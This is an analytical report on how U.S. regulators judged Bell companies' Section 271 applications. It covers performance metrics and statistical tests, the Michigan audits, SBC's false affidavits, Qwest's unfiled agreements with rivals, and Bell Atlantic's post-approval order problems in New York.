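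One of the Texas plan's 104 measures was the percentage of installation dates that SBC missed through its own fault on ordinary telephone lines and complete leased lines. The plan split this measure into six products, for example residential lines that needed a technician's visit and those that did not. It reported each product separately for four areas of the state and 220 carriers, so this one measure produced 6 × 4 × 220 = 5,280 figures. The whole plan had 2,182 figures for each carrier, so SBC tracked about 480,000 a month. SBC employed about 450 people and spent about $40 million a year to run its plans in 13 states.

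The data was split this finely because a statewide average could hide poor service to one carrier or in one city. But splitting it also left very few orders behind each figure. Most of the 480,000 figures had no orders that could lead to a payment, and SBC tested only about 103,000 figures that did during the year. Of those tests, 46% were based on fewer than ten orders or other transactions.

### Why the same delay can pass or fail

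Installation times vary even when a company treats everyone alike, because trucks break down and storms damage lines. A rival's average can therefore be worse than the incumbent's by chance. The Texas plan dealt with this by using a z-test, which divides the gap between the two averages by the size of gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (rival's average − incumbent's average) ÷ (s × √(1/n + 1/N))

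Here n is the number of the rival's orders, N is the number of the incumbent's orders, and s is the standard deviation of the incumbent's times, a measure of how widely they vary. The plan sensibly left out the variation in the rival's times. If it had been included, an incumbent that served its rival erratically would have enlarged the denominator and made its own failure harder to prove. At the 5% level, the incumbent fails if z is above about 1.645.

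Suppose the incumbent's own installations take 5 days on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the rival's take 6. If the incumbent has many thousands of orders, 1/N is close to zero. With 20 rival orders, z = 1 ÷ (5/√20), or about 0.9, and the incumbent passes. With 100 rival orders and the same one-day delay, z = 1 ÷ (5/√100) = 2.0, and the incumbent fails.

| Rival's orders in the month | z when the average gap is one day | Result | Chance of a fail if the true delay is one day |
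|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.6 | Pass | 15% |
| 20 | 0.9 | Pass | 23% |
| 100 | 2.0 | Fail | 64% |
| 400 | 4.0 | Fail | 99% |

The last column allows for the usual difference between a month's average and the true delay. An incumbent that delays every order from a small rival by a day would pass in more than three out of four months.

For measures with fewer than 30 orders, Michigan's rules called for a permutation test instead. The tester pools the rival's times with the incumbent's, draws many random groups of the rival's size, and counts how often a random group's times are as bad as the rival's. This works better with irregular data, but it can't get much more information out of 20 orders.

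Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With 10,000 rival orders, a gap of a tenth of a day gives a z of 2.0 and a fail, though no customer would notice it. SBC failed a parity test in Michigan every month from February to June 2003, on the rate of faults reported on complete business lines that rivals leased. The average gap was 0.13, and the rivals' rate was only 0.95. The FCC thought the difference was too small to have harmed competition. A pass or fail therefore depends on the volume of orders as well as the service, so a regulator also needs to see the size of the gap.

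### Forgiving some failures

A test at the 5% level is designed to fail a compliant firm one time in twenty. If the firm takes 100 independent tests, it will fail five on average, and its chance of passing them all is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. Sappington and colleagues put the Texas average at about 49 tests per carrier per month. If those were independent, a fully compliant SBC would have failed at least one test for a typical carrier in 92% of months. The true rate would differ because real tests are not independent, since one bad week can worsen several figures at once.

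SBC's plans in Texas and several other states corrected for this with a "K table". For a given number of tests, the table set how many failures to forgive and how high z had to be before a result counted as a failure. This was meant to bring the chance of any wrongful payment to a carrier back towards 5%. The correction was rough because the table grouped carriers into bands by number of tests. The chance was about 5% with 20 tests but almost 12% with 29, which fell in the same band.

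In the paper's simulation for Michigan in January 2003, a compliant SBC would have made wrongful payments to 11% of carriers with the table and 86% without it. These are percentages of carriers, so they do not measure how much money was at stake. The comparison had practical importance because Michigan's utility commission had recently voted to abolish the table.

The authors wanted the table to cover every measure. In Texas, failures on measures with fewer than ten transactions were mostly not forgiven under it, and certain measures lost forgiveness after two failures in a row. The authors warned that small carriers might build a business on payments made in error, but gave no example of one that had. They reported that the measures that lost forgiveness after repeated failures accounted for the overwhelming share of what SBC paid. A compliant firm has only a 1 in 400 chance of failing the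 same independent test twice in a row. SBC took so many tests that chance may still explain some of those payments, but it is a less plausible explanation for a repeated failure than for a single one.

The simulation also counts only one kind of error, failing a compliant firm. Forgiving failures makes that error less likely, but it also makes a discriminating firm more likely to pass. In the example above, raising the pass mark from 1.645 to 2.0 would cut the chance of detecting a one-day delay on 100 orders from 64% to 50%. BellSouth's plans tried to balance the two kinds of error, which seems better than controlling only one.

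Another proposal in the paper was to wait until a carrier had 30 orders before testing a measure. Pooling several months of orders would help small carriers, whose complaints are the hardest to prove. But a carrier with five orders a month would wait six months for its first result. Even with 30 orders, a one-day gap would pass the test.

### The Michigan figures

All this takes for granted that the figures are correct. In Michigan, regulators had to decide whether they were before the audit was finished.

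The FCC had refused Ameritech's application for Michigan in 1997. SBC later bought Ameritech, and in February 2000 the Michigan commission required an outside test. BearingPoint, formerly KPMG Consulting, again acted as a mock competitor. By October 2002 it had found that SBC satisfied 465 of 498 criteria for its ordering, repair and billing systems and related support.

BearingPoint also had to audit the metrics by checking whether SBC kept its raw data, followed the definitions and controlled changes to them, and whether an outsider could recalculate the published figures from the source records. According to the Department of Justice, BearingPoint had marked nearly half the criteria "Not Satisfied" and had not yet reached a view on another 40%. The score of 465 was good evidence that SBC's systems could work, but it did not establish that SBC's monthly reports on real carriers were accurate.

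SBC had already looked for a quicker route in July 2002, when it told the Michigan commission that it would add a review by Ernst & Young, its own financial auditor. SBC's managers attested that their reports followed the rules for each metric and that their controls over the data were effective, and Ernst & Young examined both claims. It found problems and later reported on what SBC had done to correct them.

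Competing carriers called Ernst & Young's review less rigorous than BearingPoint's. AT&T complained that Ernst & Young looked at fewer months, used no mock competitor, did not trace the raw data all the way through SBC's systems, and did not check whether a repair had broken something else. BearingPoint's threshold for reporting an error was 1%, whereas Ernst & Young ignored a discrepancy below 5% unless correcting it would turn a pass into a fail.

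SBC applied to the FCC in January 2003. On 26 February the Department of Justice declined to support the application. It did not think that an unfinished audit proved the data unreliable, but it was also concerned about SBC's trouble producing accurate bills and its history of failing to tell carriers promptly when a customer had left them. A carrier that doesn't know a customer has left keeps sending bills, and the customer blames that carrier. SBC withdrew the application on 16 April and filed again on 19 June.

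The Department of Justice withheld its support again on 16 July, this time mainly because of billing. AT&T and MCI had compared SBC's bills with their own records and reported charges for hundreds, perhaps thousands, of lines they did not serve. Both auditors had found that SBC's billing programs worked correctly when they received correct information, but the department suspected faults in the databases that fed those programs. Michigan's most relevant billing metric compared bills with SBC's tables of rates and did not check the information about the lines, so it could not show whether the department was right.

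SBC argued that carriers had disputed 12.1% of its Michigan billings over 16 months, a share similar to that in states where it already had approval. The department doubted that this figure had any value as evidence. SBC had not explained how it calculated the figure, which might have left out errors that SBC admitted. A single average over 16 months also could not show a trend. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, Verizon had published monthly figures, which fell from 26.59% of charges in February 2001 to 2.21% in June.

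The department did not fully accept either side's view of the audits. Ernst & Young's audit was useful because it had uncovered many important problems, but its narrower scope limited how far the department could rely on it. SBC was partly to blame for BearingPoint's delays because it had been slow to document how it calculated its metrics. The department thought SBC should not benefit from those delays by dismissing BearingPoint's audit as incomplete.

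### Why the FCC accepted the data

The FCC approved the application on 17 September 2003, the last day allowed. It had never required a completed audit and had relied on reviews like Ernst & Young's in Missouri, Texas and California. It therefore treated Ernst & Young's review as enough to show that the data were generally reliable, unless BearingPoint's findings proved otherwise.

The FCC then narrowed what could count as proof by applying Ernst & Young's 5% threshold to BearingPoint's results, disregarding problems that SBC had fixed before February 2003, and concentrating on the metrics it normally used to judge applications. That left eight figures that BearingPoint could not reproduce. Four came from a one-time calculation error in August 2002. The FCC attributed two others to BearingPoint's misreading of the rules, and the last two to both misreading and SBC's use of the wrong records.

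These explanations are plausible, and the FCC was right that an old error need not affect new data. But BearingPoint's recalculation covered July to September 2002, while the FCC judged SBC on its figures for February to June 2003. For the two metrics with wrong records, the FCC accepted SBC's account of the repair while BearingPoint was still retesting. So the FCC had reasonable grounds to think the later figures were better, but no finished independent recalculation of them.

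On billing, the FCC agreed that the metrics would miss many kinds of error. It relied instead on the rest of the evidence, including SBC's internal checks, BearingPoint's tests of the billing systems and a letter from one carrier that had seen "marked improvement". It concluded that the mistakes were isolated and typical of billing on that scale. SBC, the carriers and the state were still negotiating better billing metrics when the FCC gave its approval.

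### Honest figures, wrong impressions

The Michigan record shows several ways a figure can mislead. The cases below come from the FCC's decision and the Department of Justice's evaluations.

| Problem | What happened | Documented or alleged? |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | SBC counted internal orders in two measures of installation speed that should have left them out | Documented: Ernst & Young identified the problem and SBC changed its code from February 2003 |
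| Definitions | SBC and BearingPoint disagreed over how to time SBC's answers to carriers' enquiries; SBC rewrote the rule to fit its own reading | Documented: the state commission approved the change |
| Averages | AT&T lost access to one ordering interface for 13.5 hours in late 2002; SBC's average across all carriers was about 5 hours | Documented: the FCC found the two figures consistent |
| Restated data | SBC revised its fault-report figures for the months BearingPoint had examined | Documented |
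| Missing records | SBC did not keep some performance data for as long as state rules required | Documented: BearingPoint found the gap |
| Unmeasured changes | SBC altered procedures without warning carriers, while following the letter of its notice process | Documented by the state commission; AT&T's figure of over 50,000 affected orders across the Midwest is an allegation |
| Unmeasured billing errors | The billing metric did not check whether SBC had the right lines on record | The gap is documented; the number of wrong bills is alleged |
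| Unmeasured behaviour | Technicians ran down a rival to its own customers | Alleged by TDS Metrocom; SBC knew of five reports in its Midwest region |

None of these cases proves that SBC meant to deceive anyone, and some errors counted against it. Until April 2003, SBC could not separate quick searches for loop information from longer ones, which made it look slower than it was. Rivals could also choose definitions that favored their case. AT&T sometimes reported outages in "user hours", multiplying the length of each outage by the number of AT&T staff logged on, and the FCC thought this exaggerated the problem.

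A very large denominator can be just as misleading. Sappington and colleagues report that SBC made payments on only 0.01% of the 4.9 billion Texas transactions that could have triggered them, and conclude that it met the standard 99.99% of the time. That is about 28 million transactions per carrier in a year. No carrier orders that many telephone lines, so most of the transactions must be automated events, and the 99.99% figure is almost no evidence about installations or repairs. Their count by test is more useful. On parity measures, SBC's service to rivals was significantly better than its service to itself 2.3 times as often as it was significantly worse.

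Goodhart's law gives a more general reason to distrust a metric once money depends on it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers try to use them for control. People now apply the idea much more widely, usually in the form that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, a company that misses few installation dates is probably well organised if it has no financial reason to improve that figure. Once it has to pay for each miss, it can hire more technicians, which improves both the figure and the service. But it can also improve the figure without necessarily improving the service, by promising later dates or moving staff away from work that nobody measures.

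The FCC gave more weight to missed installation dates than to average installation times, because carriers sometimes asked for later dates and so lengthened the average themselves. That is a fair objection, but a company can also avoid missing dates by promising later ones, and the average would reveal this. A regulator is therefore better off watching both.

### Many metrics, one index or the market itself?

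Sappington and colleagues thought that hundreds of separate targets led a company to chase the targets at the expense of what its customers wanted. They asked readers to imagine two services with a benchmark of 95% each. A carrier might be just as happy with 97% on the one it cares about and 90% on the other, yet the incumbent would have to pay for missing the second. They proposed replacing the separate tests with a weighted index for each way of using the incumbent's network:

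index = sum of [weight × (service to rival − service to self) ÷ service to self]

The calculation reverses the sign where necessary, so a positive number always means better service to the rival. For measures without a retail equivalent, the benchmark replaces the carrier's service to itself. A carrier would have at most three indexes, so there would be far fewer false alarms, but with three independent tests at the 5% level, a compliant firm would still fail at least one about 14% of the time. Verizon's plan in New York already used something similar.

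However, good results can cancel out bad ones in the index. In the paper's example for complete leased lines, missed installation dates have a weight of 25% and repair time 21%. Suppose SBC meets 90% of its own installation dates and 99% of a rival's, but takes 22 hours to repair the rival's lines and 20 to repair its own. The first difference adds 0.025 to the index and the second subtracts 0.021. If everything else is equal, the index is slightly positive and SBC passes, although the rival's customers wait longer for repairs.

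The authors considered this kind of offsetting an advantage. It would be one if the weights reflected what customers valued, but nobody had measured that. SBC's experts supplied the example's measures and weights, and the authors wanted a panel from both sides of the industry to choose the real ones. The example has no measure for the accuracy of wholesale bills, the issue that most troubled the Justice Department in Michigan. An index reduces the number of targets a company can game one by one, but it makes control over the weights far more valuable. It would work better as a summary alongside the detailed figures than as a replacement for them.

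A regulator can also check whether competitors have entered the market, which is where the Department of Justice began its analysis. An incumbent can adjust a metric's definition more easily than it can fake the presence of large competitors. By December 2002, competing carriers served 21.7% of Michigan's lines, strong evidence that they could obtain service in large volumes.

Even so, the count depended on which lines were included. Sprint complained that SBC had credited it with local lines that it used only for dial-up internet access, and the FCC relied on the state's survey instead. Entry also depends on prices and the supply of capital, so a low count does not prove obstruction. A high count comes too late to help the carriers that gave up, and it gives little guidance on what to repair.

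Market entry also does not guarantee that competition will last. About 64% of the competitors' lines in Michigan were complete lines leased from SBC, and the state commission said that its support for the application assumed the FCC would keep requiring SBC to lease them. The Department of Justice acknowledged how many customers had switched to competitors but twice declined to support approval. Market entry was the best single check on whether the metrics were meaningful, but regulators still needed the metrics to identify which part of the service was failing and for whom.

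## How did telephone companies get round the checklist before approval?

In Michigan, regulators argued over figures that SBC had defined, calculated or recorded badly. The FCC also relied on sworn statements from a company's employees and on objections from competing carriers, and it had only 90 days to weigh this evidence. In Kansas and Oklahoma, SBC gave the FCC false statements. Qwest, the Bell company in Minnesota, made private deals with carriers that then did not take part in its case. Both companies also faced investigations for selling long-distance service before they had permission.

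### Three false affidavits

A carrier that wants to sell DSL needs to know whether the customer has a copper line, because DSL generally does not work over fibre. SBC's loop-qualification system let competing carriers look this up. When SBC applied for approval in Kansas and Oklahoma on 26 October 2000, it was the first applicant required to show that it gave competing carriers the same loop information it had itself.

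In November a competing carrier, IP Communications, told the FCC that when an address had both copper and fibre lines, the system reported only the fibre, so a carrier that needed copper would wrongly conclude that it could not serve the customer. On 11 December SBC replied with affidavits from three employees, Angela Cullen, Mark Welch and Carol Chapman, who swore that the system searched for a line just as it would when filling an order. If that had been true, the system would have found the copper line, because an order for DSL needs copper. In fact it reported whichever line came first in SBC's records, so IP was wrong about how the system chose a line but right that it could miss the copper. The FCC believed SBC and approved the application in January 2001.

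The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture and Order* (2001) traces how the error got into three sworn statements. An SBC lawyer, apparently without consulting any specialist, wrote a description of the system and emailed it to Cullen, who pasted it into a message asking colleagues to confirm it. One of them, Dennis Schuessler, did no research but replied that it was "basically accurate", and left the technical details to John Mileham, who managed the system. Mileham never answered, and Cullen went ahead without him. Welch's affidavit had one sentence on the system, and he could not remember who had written it. Chapman, who had suggested that he mention the system, relied on his draft and Cullen's when she wrote her own, so the three affidavits were far from independent.

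Mileham had written an accurate description in August 2000 and sent it to SBC's legal department and to Chapman, who later said she had misread it. He also edited Welch's draft before SBC filed it, and left the false sentence in.

The error came to light because Schuessler read the FCC's decision in early February and noticed that it did not match what he had learned in a case in Illinois. He told Cullen, who reminded him that he had reviewed her affidavit. He told Welch, who said that the system "had to work" that way. He did not speak to Chapman until 6 March. She called Mileham, learned that the affidavits were wrong, and alerted SBC's lawyers. SBC told FCC staff in late March, when it was about to apply in Missouri, where it used the same system and would have to describe it again. The rules allowed at most 30 days for a formal correction, but SBC did not file one until 13 April, after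 the FCC's enforcement staff had asked whether it intended to.

In October 2001 the FCC proposed a fine of $2.52 million, which it divided as follows.

| Conduct | Proposed fine |
|---|---|
| Filing the false affidavits | None |
| Correcting them too late | $1,200,000 |
| Misleading investigators about how the error happened | $120,000 |
| Failing to train staff as SBC had promised in a 1999 settlement | $1,200,000 |

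The FCC did not penalize SBC for the false affidavits themselves because its rule against misrepresentation required an intent to deceive, and no rule prohibited negligence in collecting evidence. The FCC thought the record showed "sloppiness" rather than a plan to mislead it.

The FCC took a harsher view of Mileham's explanation. He had sworn that he must have skipped the false sentence because he read Welch's draft "late at night", but the email returning his edits was stamped 12:08 p.m. He also said that a computer crash had wiped out about 300 emails, including Cullen's question. Yet he had once worked in computer support, had not tried to recover the emails, and had told nobody at SBC about the loss. The FCC concluded that he had apparently meant to mislead its investigators. SBC argued that it was not responsible for what he had said, but the FCC rejected this, noting that SBC had relied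 on his affidavit in its own report.

Carelessness is a plausible explanation for the original affidavits. Judging by the emails, the people involved each seem to have assumed that someone else had checked, and Mileham was already preparing a change that would make the system find copper lines. But the one person who certainly knew the truth had edited a false affidavit and then, in the FCC's view, lied about it, so the case for an innocent mistake is weaker than the word "sloppiness" suggests. Punishing only deliberate falsehood would also create a bad incentive, because a company would be safer if its lawyers drafted the evidence and nobody asked the expert. Requiring each witness to show a reasonable basis for a sworn statement would remove that advantage.

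SBC kept its permission. The FCC decided that the system had satisfied Section 271 all along, because the problem arose no more than 5% of the time and a carrier could request a manual search for copper at no extra charge. The FCC may have been right, but the 5% was SBC's own estimate, and the FCC had said in its approval order that the practice, if real, would "appear to violate" its rules. The FCC also acknowledged that the late correction had deprived other parties of the chance to ask it to reconsider.

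In May 2002, SBC settled two investigations by paying $3.6 million and agreeing to new procedures for checking its witnesses' sworn statements (FCC, 2002). The investigations also covered inaccurate affidavits in its Missouri application. The payment equalled about three hours of SBC's operating income in 2000, which totalled $10.7 billion for the year.

### Rivals who kept quiet

The 1996 Act required incumbents to file any agreement they made with a competing carrier for state approval. Other carriers could then see the terms and adopt them. In the summer of 2001 Minnesota's Department of Commerce began investigating whether Qwest, which had taken over U S West, was treating its rivals unfairly. In February 2002 it complained to the state commission about eleven agreements that Qwest had not filed. It later added a twelfth, an oral promise to give the carrier McLeodUSA discounts of 6.5%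 to 10% on everything it bought from October 2000 to the end of 2001.

That September a state administrative law judge, Allan Klein, found that Qwest had knowingly and intentionally broken the law. The twelve agreements contained 26 provisions that Qwest should have disclosed, and he counted each as a violation. Six of the agreements were with the carrier Eschelon, three were with McLeodUSA, and the others were with Covad, USLink and a group of ten small carriers.

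Some of the terms concerned regulators more than telephone lines. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2004) lists what the judge found that Qwest had tried to do:

- get round the rule that let other carriers adopt the same terms;
- keep carriers out of its Section 271 proceedings;
- keep carriers out of the review of its merger with U S West;
- prevent negative information about its performance from coming out in the Section 271 proceeding;
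- have a carrier speak up for it in various proceedings when asked.

The state commission adopted the judge's findings in November 2002. It later concluded that Qwest had profited from the deals because, in return, Eschelon and McLeodUSA had stayed neutral in Qwest's Section 271 case.

When rivals do not complain about a service, a regulator can normally take their silence as evidence that it is good. Suppose that two carriers use a service, and that each would independently report it with a probability of 80% if it were bad. Both would stay silent about a bad service only 4% of the time, so their silence is strong evidence. If they have agreed not to complain, however, they will be silent either way, and the regulator learns nothing. The percentages are invented, but regulators did reason this way. In its evaluation of Qwest's Minnesota application, the Department of Justice concluded that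 the market was open to carriers reselling Qwest's service "due largely to the absence" of complaints from them. But the state commission had found that the secret agreements discriminated over resale.

The FCC made the problem worse by leaving rivals to rebut any plausible case a company made. A company could win a point without improving anything if it bought the silence of the carriers that would have objected.

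AT&T argued that this had happened in Minnesota. According to AT&T, Eschelon and McLeodUSA were the only carriers using a leased service package called UNE-Star, and Qwest had used data on that package to show that its ordering systems worked. The carriers best able to challenge the data had agreed to stay out of the state's case. The FCC replied that Qwest was moving customers off UNE-Star and that Qwest's current figures did not rely mainly on the package. The FCC also said it had already approved Qwest in twelve other states on essentially the same facts.

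The first reply is reasonable about the figures, but it does not replace the testimony that the two carriers might have given. Two of the Minnesota commissioners thought that the carriers' absence had harmed the state's proceedings. The reference to other states' approvals is weaker still, because silence could have distorted the evidence there too. However, most of the twelve agreements had ended by the time Qwest applied to the FCC for Minnesota, which probably limited the damage to the federal record.

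### What the secret agreements cost

In February 2003 the Minnesota commission fined Qwest $25.95 million and ordered it to compensate the carriers it had left out of the deals, through credits and discounts. Channel Futures' *Qwest Probes Don't End with Minnesota* (2003), a trade-press report, called the fine a record and noted that several other states had opened investigations.

Qwest argued in court that the law did not clearly define which agreements it had to file, and that the commission had set the fine high to force it to accept the compensation order. District Judge Montgomery (2004), in *Qwest Corporation v. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission*, upheld the fine but struck down the compensation order because state law gave the commission no power to issue it. Circuit Judge Lay (2005), in *Qwest Corporation v. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission*, affirmed both rulings.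 He accepted that the commission had intended the fine partly as pressure, but found that it had properly considered the factors in the statute. On the claim that the law was unclear, Qwest had admitted knowing that it had to file the agreements with favourable rates. The excluded carriers, which the deals had harmed, therefore got nothing from the compensation order.

In March 2004 the FCC proposed a separate fine of $9 million, then the largest in its history, against Qwest for filing 46 agreements late, 34 in Minnesota and twelve in Arizona. Only four of the 46 were among the judge's twelve. Many of the others covered routine matters such as caller-name databases and directory assistance, and the FCC did not decide whether any of the 46 had led to discrimination. The agreements are evidence of secrecy, but most should not be counted as deals to buy silence.

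Qwest timed its compliance partly around its applications for approval. In October 2002 the FCC ruled that companies must file any agreement creating continuing obligations about matters such as interconnection, leased lines or resale. Qwest filed old agreements in other states as it prepared to apply there, but it held back those in Minnesota until 25 and 26 March 2003 and applied to the FCC on 28 March. It admitted that the coming application had influenced the timing. It filed the Arizona agreements in May, saying it was by then less worried that regulators would treat the filing as an admission of liability.

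Qwest argued that many of the documents were standard forms whose terms were available to any carrier, that the law set no filing deadline, and that it had already given the Minnesota agreements to state investigators. The FCC answered that giving documents to an investigator did not let other carriers adopt the terms. It also pointed out that Qwest had instructed staff, in training notes from September 2002, to file agreements even for services already on its public list of terms. In December 2002 Qwest assured the FCC that it had filed all the agreements still in effect in nine states. After the FCC opened its investigation in June 2003, Qwest filed another 53 agreements from six states.

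The legal maximum was $1.2 million for each agreement, or $55.2 million in all. The FCC thought that excessive, partly because Qwest also faced state penalties. Qwest's parent company had revenue of $3.6 billion in the second quarter of 2003, so the Minnesota fine and the proposed federal one together came to less than a day's revenue. That comparison understates the burden of the fines, because the company lost money that quarter. Neither of the FCC's notices estimated what entry into long distance was worth to SBC or Qwest, so we can't tell from them whether breaking the rules was profitable.

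### Selling before permission

A company can also start offering the service before it has approval. In 2003 the FCC settled with SBC and Qwest over long-distance service they had offered without authority.

SBC had already paid $1.3 million in 1999 to settle an investigation connected with its takeover of Southern New England Telephone. The FCC had been investigating whether SBC broke Section 271 and the related rules on keeping long distance in a separate affiliate, and whether SBC employees made inaccurate statements about them. SBC promised to train the staff who dealt with the FCC. Its failure to train Chapman accounted for $1.2 million of the fine proposed in 2001. The FCC said that the earlier payment had apparently not deterred SBC, and that it was unclear whether the new maximum would.

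Selling long-distance service before approval weakens a company's incentive to meet the checklist, though it does not corrupt the evidence about the local network as a false affidavit does. Section 271 worked by making delay expensive, and a company already earning some long-distance revenue loses less by waiting. A settlement for a fixed sum deters early selling only if the sum exceeds what the company earned from it.

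### Punish separately, or withhold permission?

Four Minnesota commissioners took part in the state's review of Qwest's application. The chair supported approval because the state was already dealing with the past discrimination. The other three opposed approval. Phyllis Reha wanted Qwest to agree to the compensation order first, and Gregory Scott and Marshall Johnson wanted it to carry out the penalties and admit wrongdoing.

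The Department of Justice accepted the state's finding that the violations were "knowing and intentional". In an earlier evaluation, it had said that such conduct, if proven, could justify suspending or revoking a company's permission. But it did not think past discrimination was relevant to its own question, whether the local market was now open. It deferred to the FCC's decisions in other states and recommended approval.

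The FCC approved Qwest's application on 25 June 2003. It found that other carriers could now adopt every agreement still in force. The state had ruled on the 34 late agreements on 12 June, and the approved terms had become available on 23 June, two days before the FCC's decision. The FCC acknowledged that Qwest had not shown compliance on the day it applied, so it waived its own rule that an application must be complete when filed. It referred the late filings to its enforcement staff.

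*Separate Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps* explains why Copps voted for approval although a majority of the state commission opposed it. He normally deferred to state commissions, but he was satisfied that Qwest had met the checklist and thought separate investigations were a better way to resolve charges of past violations. He also called for "rigorous and sustained follow-through".

There is a good case for this approach. Section 271 was meant to open markets, and competing carriers served about 27% of Minnesota's lines. Refusing permission would have denied customers another long-distance company because of conduct that had mostly ended. A separate proceeding also gives the company a fair chance to contest the charges, which a 90-day review cannot do. Litigation over the Minnesota penalties lasted until November 2005. If the FCC had followed Reha, it would have required Qwest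 to accept a compensation order that turned out to be unlawful in order to get permission.

The case against it is that a separate fine was a much weaker threat. Federal law capped the fine for each violation whatever the permission was worth, while a refusal would have hurt Qwest more the more it valued long distance. Qwest's behaviour supports this. It filed its Minnesota agreements within days of applying there, but the Minnesota fine did not lead it to file promptly in Arizona. Enforcement may even have delayed the Arizona filing, because Qwest feared that filing would look like a confession.

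A fine also cannot recover evidence that the regulator never heard. If a company once overcharged a rival but has stopped, the regulator can punish it separately and still judge correctly whether the market is open, but buying a witness's silence affects that judgment directly. The FCC could have addressed this without refusing Qwest indefinitely, by requiring every applicant to disclose any agreement that limited what a carrier could tell regulators, releasing the carriers from those terms, and taking their evidence before it decided.

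## Did compliance last after approval?

Bell Atlantic began selling long-distance service in New York on 5 January 2000. On 7 February the FCC began investigating whether the company was losing orders that its rivals submitted. By June the ordering systems were working much better, and Bell Atlantic kept its permission throughout. This was the first test of the two tools against backsliding: the performance assurance plan and the FCC's power to suspend a company's permission.

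### Bill credits and the threat of suspension

Many state commissions had no legal power to make a Bell company pay automatic penalties. Shiman and Rosenworcel (2001), an economist and a lawyer on the FCC's staff, explain in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Section 271 Five Years After the Telecommunications Act* that the companies voluntarily accepted penalty plans, with the FCC's encouragement, while seeking approval. The states thus used the prospect of approval to obtain penalties that would still apply after approval, when that incentive would be gone.

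Bell Atlantic merged with GTE in 2000 and became Verizon. Verizon's *Performance Assurance Plan* (2006), a later version of the New York plan, shows how a missed metric becomes a bill credit, which reduces what a competing carrier owes. Each month Verizon scored its service in three areas: leased loops, resale, and the lines connecting its network to its rivals' networks. Each score was a weighted average of many metrics. For example, completing basic hot cuts on time had a weight of 20, while the speed of one fault-reporting computer system had a weight of 2. If a score was worse than chance would normally explain, carriers received credits. They could receive up to $1.25 million a month for loops, or $2.5 million if a doubling rule applied.

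Under the plan, Verizon also owed credits if it missed the standard on any critical measure, however good the rest of its service was. A carrier that got especially bad service could receive a credit even when Verizon met the standard for carriers as a whole.

Total credits could not exceed about $101.2 million a year, roughly half for the three scores and half for the critical measures. A cap protects a company from ruinous payments after one bad year, but it also tells the company in advance the most it will pay for bad service. Once a score reaches the bottom of the scale, the company pays nothing more if service gets even worse.

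The FCC's bigger threat was to suspend or revoke the permission after a hearing, which might be held only in writing. Its *Overview of Enforcement Authority* describes a mild form of suspension, a "stand-still" order, under which a company would keep its long-distance customers but could not advertise or sign up new ones. The FCC appears never to have used even this milder penalty. The overview recounts the New York case and mentions no suspension there or anywhere else, though that does not prove there were none.

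### The missing orders

Carriers depended on the notices that Bell Atlantic sent as it processed their orders. If the final notice, about billing, never came, a carrier that started charging its new customer risked having the customer billed twice. The FCC's *Bell Atlantic-New York Authorization Under Section 271 of the Communications Act* (2000), which settled the investigation, defines an order as "lost" if Bell Atlantic could not find it and told the carrier to resend it, and as "mishandled" if Bell Atlantic received it but failed to send a notice on time.

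Carriers reported missing notices by filing trouble tickets with Bell Atlantic's help desk, and one ticket could cover many orders. The company gave the FCC these figures:

| Period | Orders covered by trouble tickets | Average per day (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| November 1999 | 33,000 | 1,100 |
| December 1999 | 60,000 | 1,900 |
| January 2000 | More than 86,000 | 2,800 |
| 1–11 February | 48,000 | 4,400 |
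| 12–19 February | 28,133 | 3,500 |
| 20–23 February | 18,454 | 4,600 |

The FCC thought the evidence suggested that Bell Atlantic's service had deteriorated after it entered the long-distance market. Service did get worse after entry, but the decline had already begun. The number of orders in trouble rose by 82% from November to December, faster than in the following month. The FCC did not approve the application until late December, so Bell Atlantic still had a strong incentive to impress it during most of the 82% rise. Losing that incentive after approval therefore cannot explain how the problem began.

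The growth in orders is a more likely cause. Competing carriers said the systems could not handle large commercial volumes. Monthly orders for leased parts of the network had grown eightfold between January and September 1999. The tickets for January 2000 covered more orders than carriers had placed for those parts in all of September. KPMG had run its stress test at 150% of the busiest hour Bell Atlantic had reported by then, but that margin gave little protection if orders kept growing at that rate.

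Approval may still have made the problem worse. The average number of tickets per day more than doubled between December and early February, and Bell Atlantic changed its hardware, software and procedures only in February and early March. It might have acted sooner if its application had still been pending, but the ticket counts are not enough to establish that. They do not show what share of all orders failed, and carriers may have reported some failures weeks late.

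The timing also points to a weakness in the approval process. The FCC relied mainly on figures up to September, so it approved the company just as complaints were rising. If it had required figures up to the day of the decision, it could have seen the increase, but rivals would have had less time to check them.

### What the settlement required

On 9 March 2000 the FCC and Bell Atlantic agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that the FCC could enforce as an order. Bell Atlantic agreed to pay $3 million to the Treasury and to file weekly reports, sworn by a company officer, on three new metrics. These measured how often it took no more than three business days to clear a ticket about a missing notice, to confirm or reject an order, and to send the billing notice after finishing the work.

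If the average of the three fell below 90% for two weeks running, Bell Atlantic would owe $4 million. A third bad week would cost another $8 million, and a fourth another $12 million. Instead of making any of these payments, the company could stop advertising and selling long distance to new customers until it had met the standard for two consecutive weeks. A sales halt had been the FCC's most practical threat, but because the choice was now Bell Atlantic's, the company would never have to accept a halt that cost more than the payment.

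The new metrics could also mislead. Bell Atlantic could clear a ticket by asking the carrier to resend the order, so a lost order could count as a success. After the first two weeks, the figures covered only orders sent through the company's new software. Channel Futures' trade-press report *Bell Atlantic's OSS Problems Spill Out of N.Y* (2000) says carriers were still testing that software before moving all their orders to it, so the figures would miss problems on the old system. An average of 90% could also mean 100% on two metrics and 70% on the third.

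Release from the decree was harder to earn. Bell Atlantic had to average 95% in each of four consecutive weeks with no metric below 90%, or keep every metric at 90% or more for twelve weeks. It also had to confirm orders promptly and stop its systems from rejecting resubmitted orders as duplicates.

The FCC settled without finding a violation, and Bell Atlantic "expressly" denied any. Commissioner Gloria Tristani dissented, pointing out that the approval decision had warned that a "systemic problem" with these notices, affecting a significant number of orders, would justify a finding of noncompliance. She wanted Bell Atlantic to show why the FCC should not stop it from selling long distance to new customers. That would have put the burden of proof back on the company, where it had been before approval.

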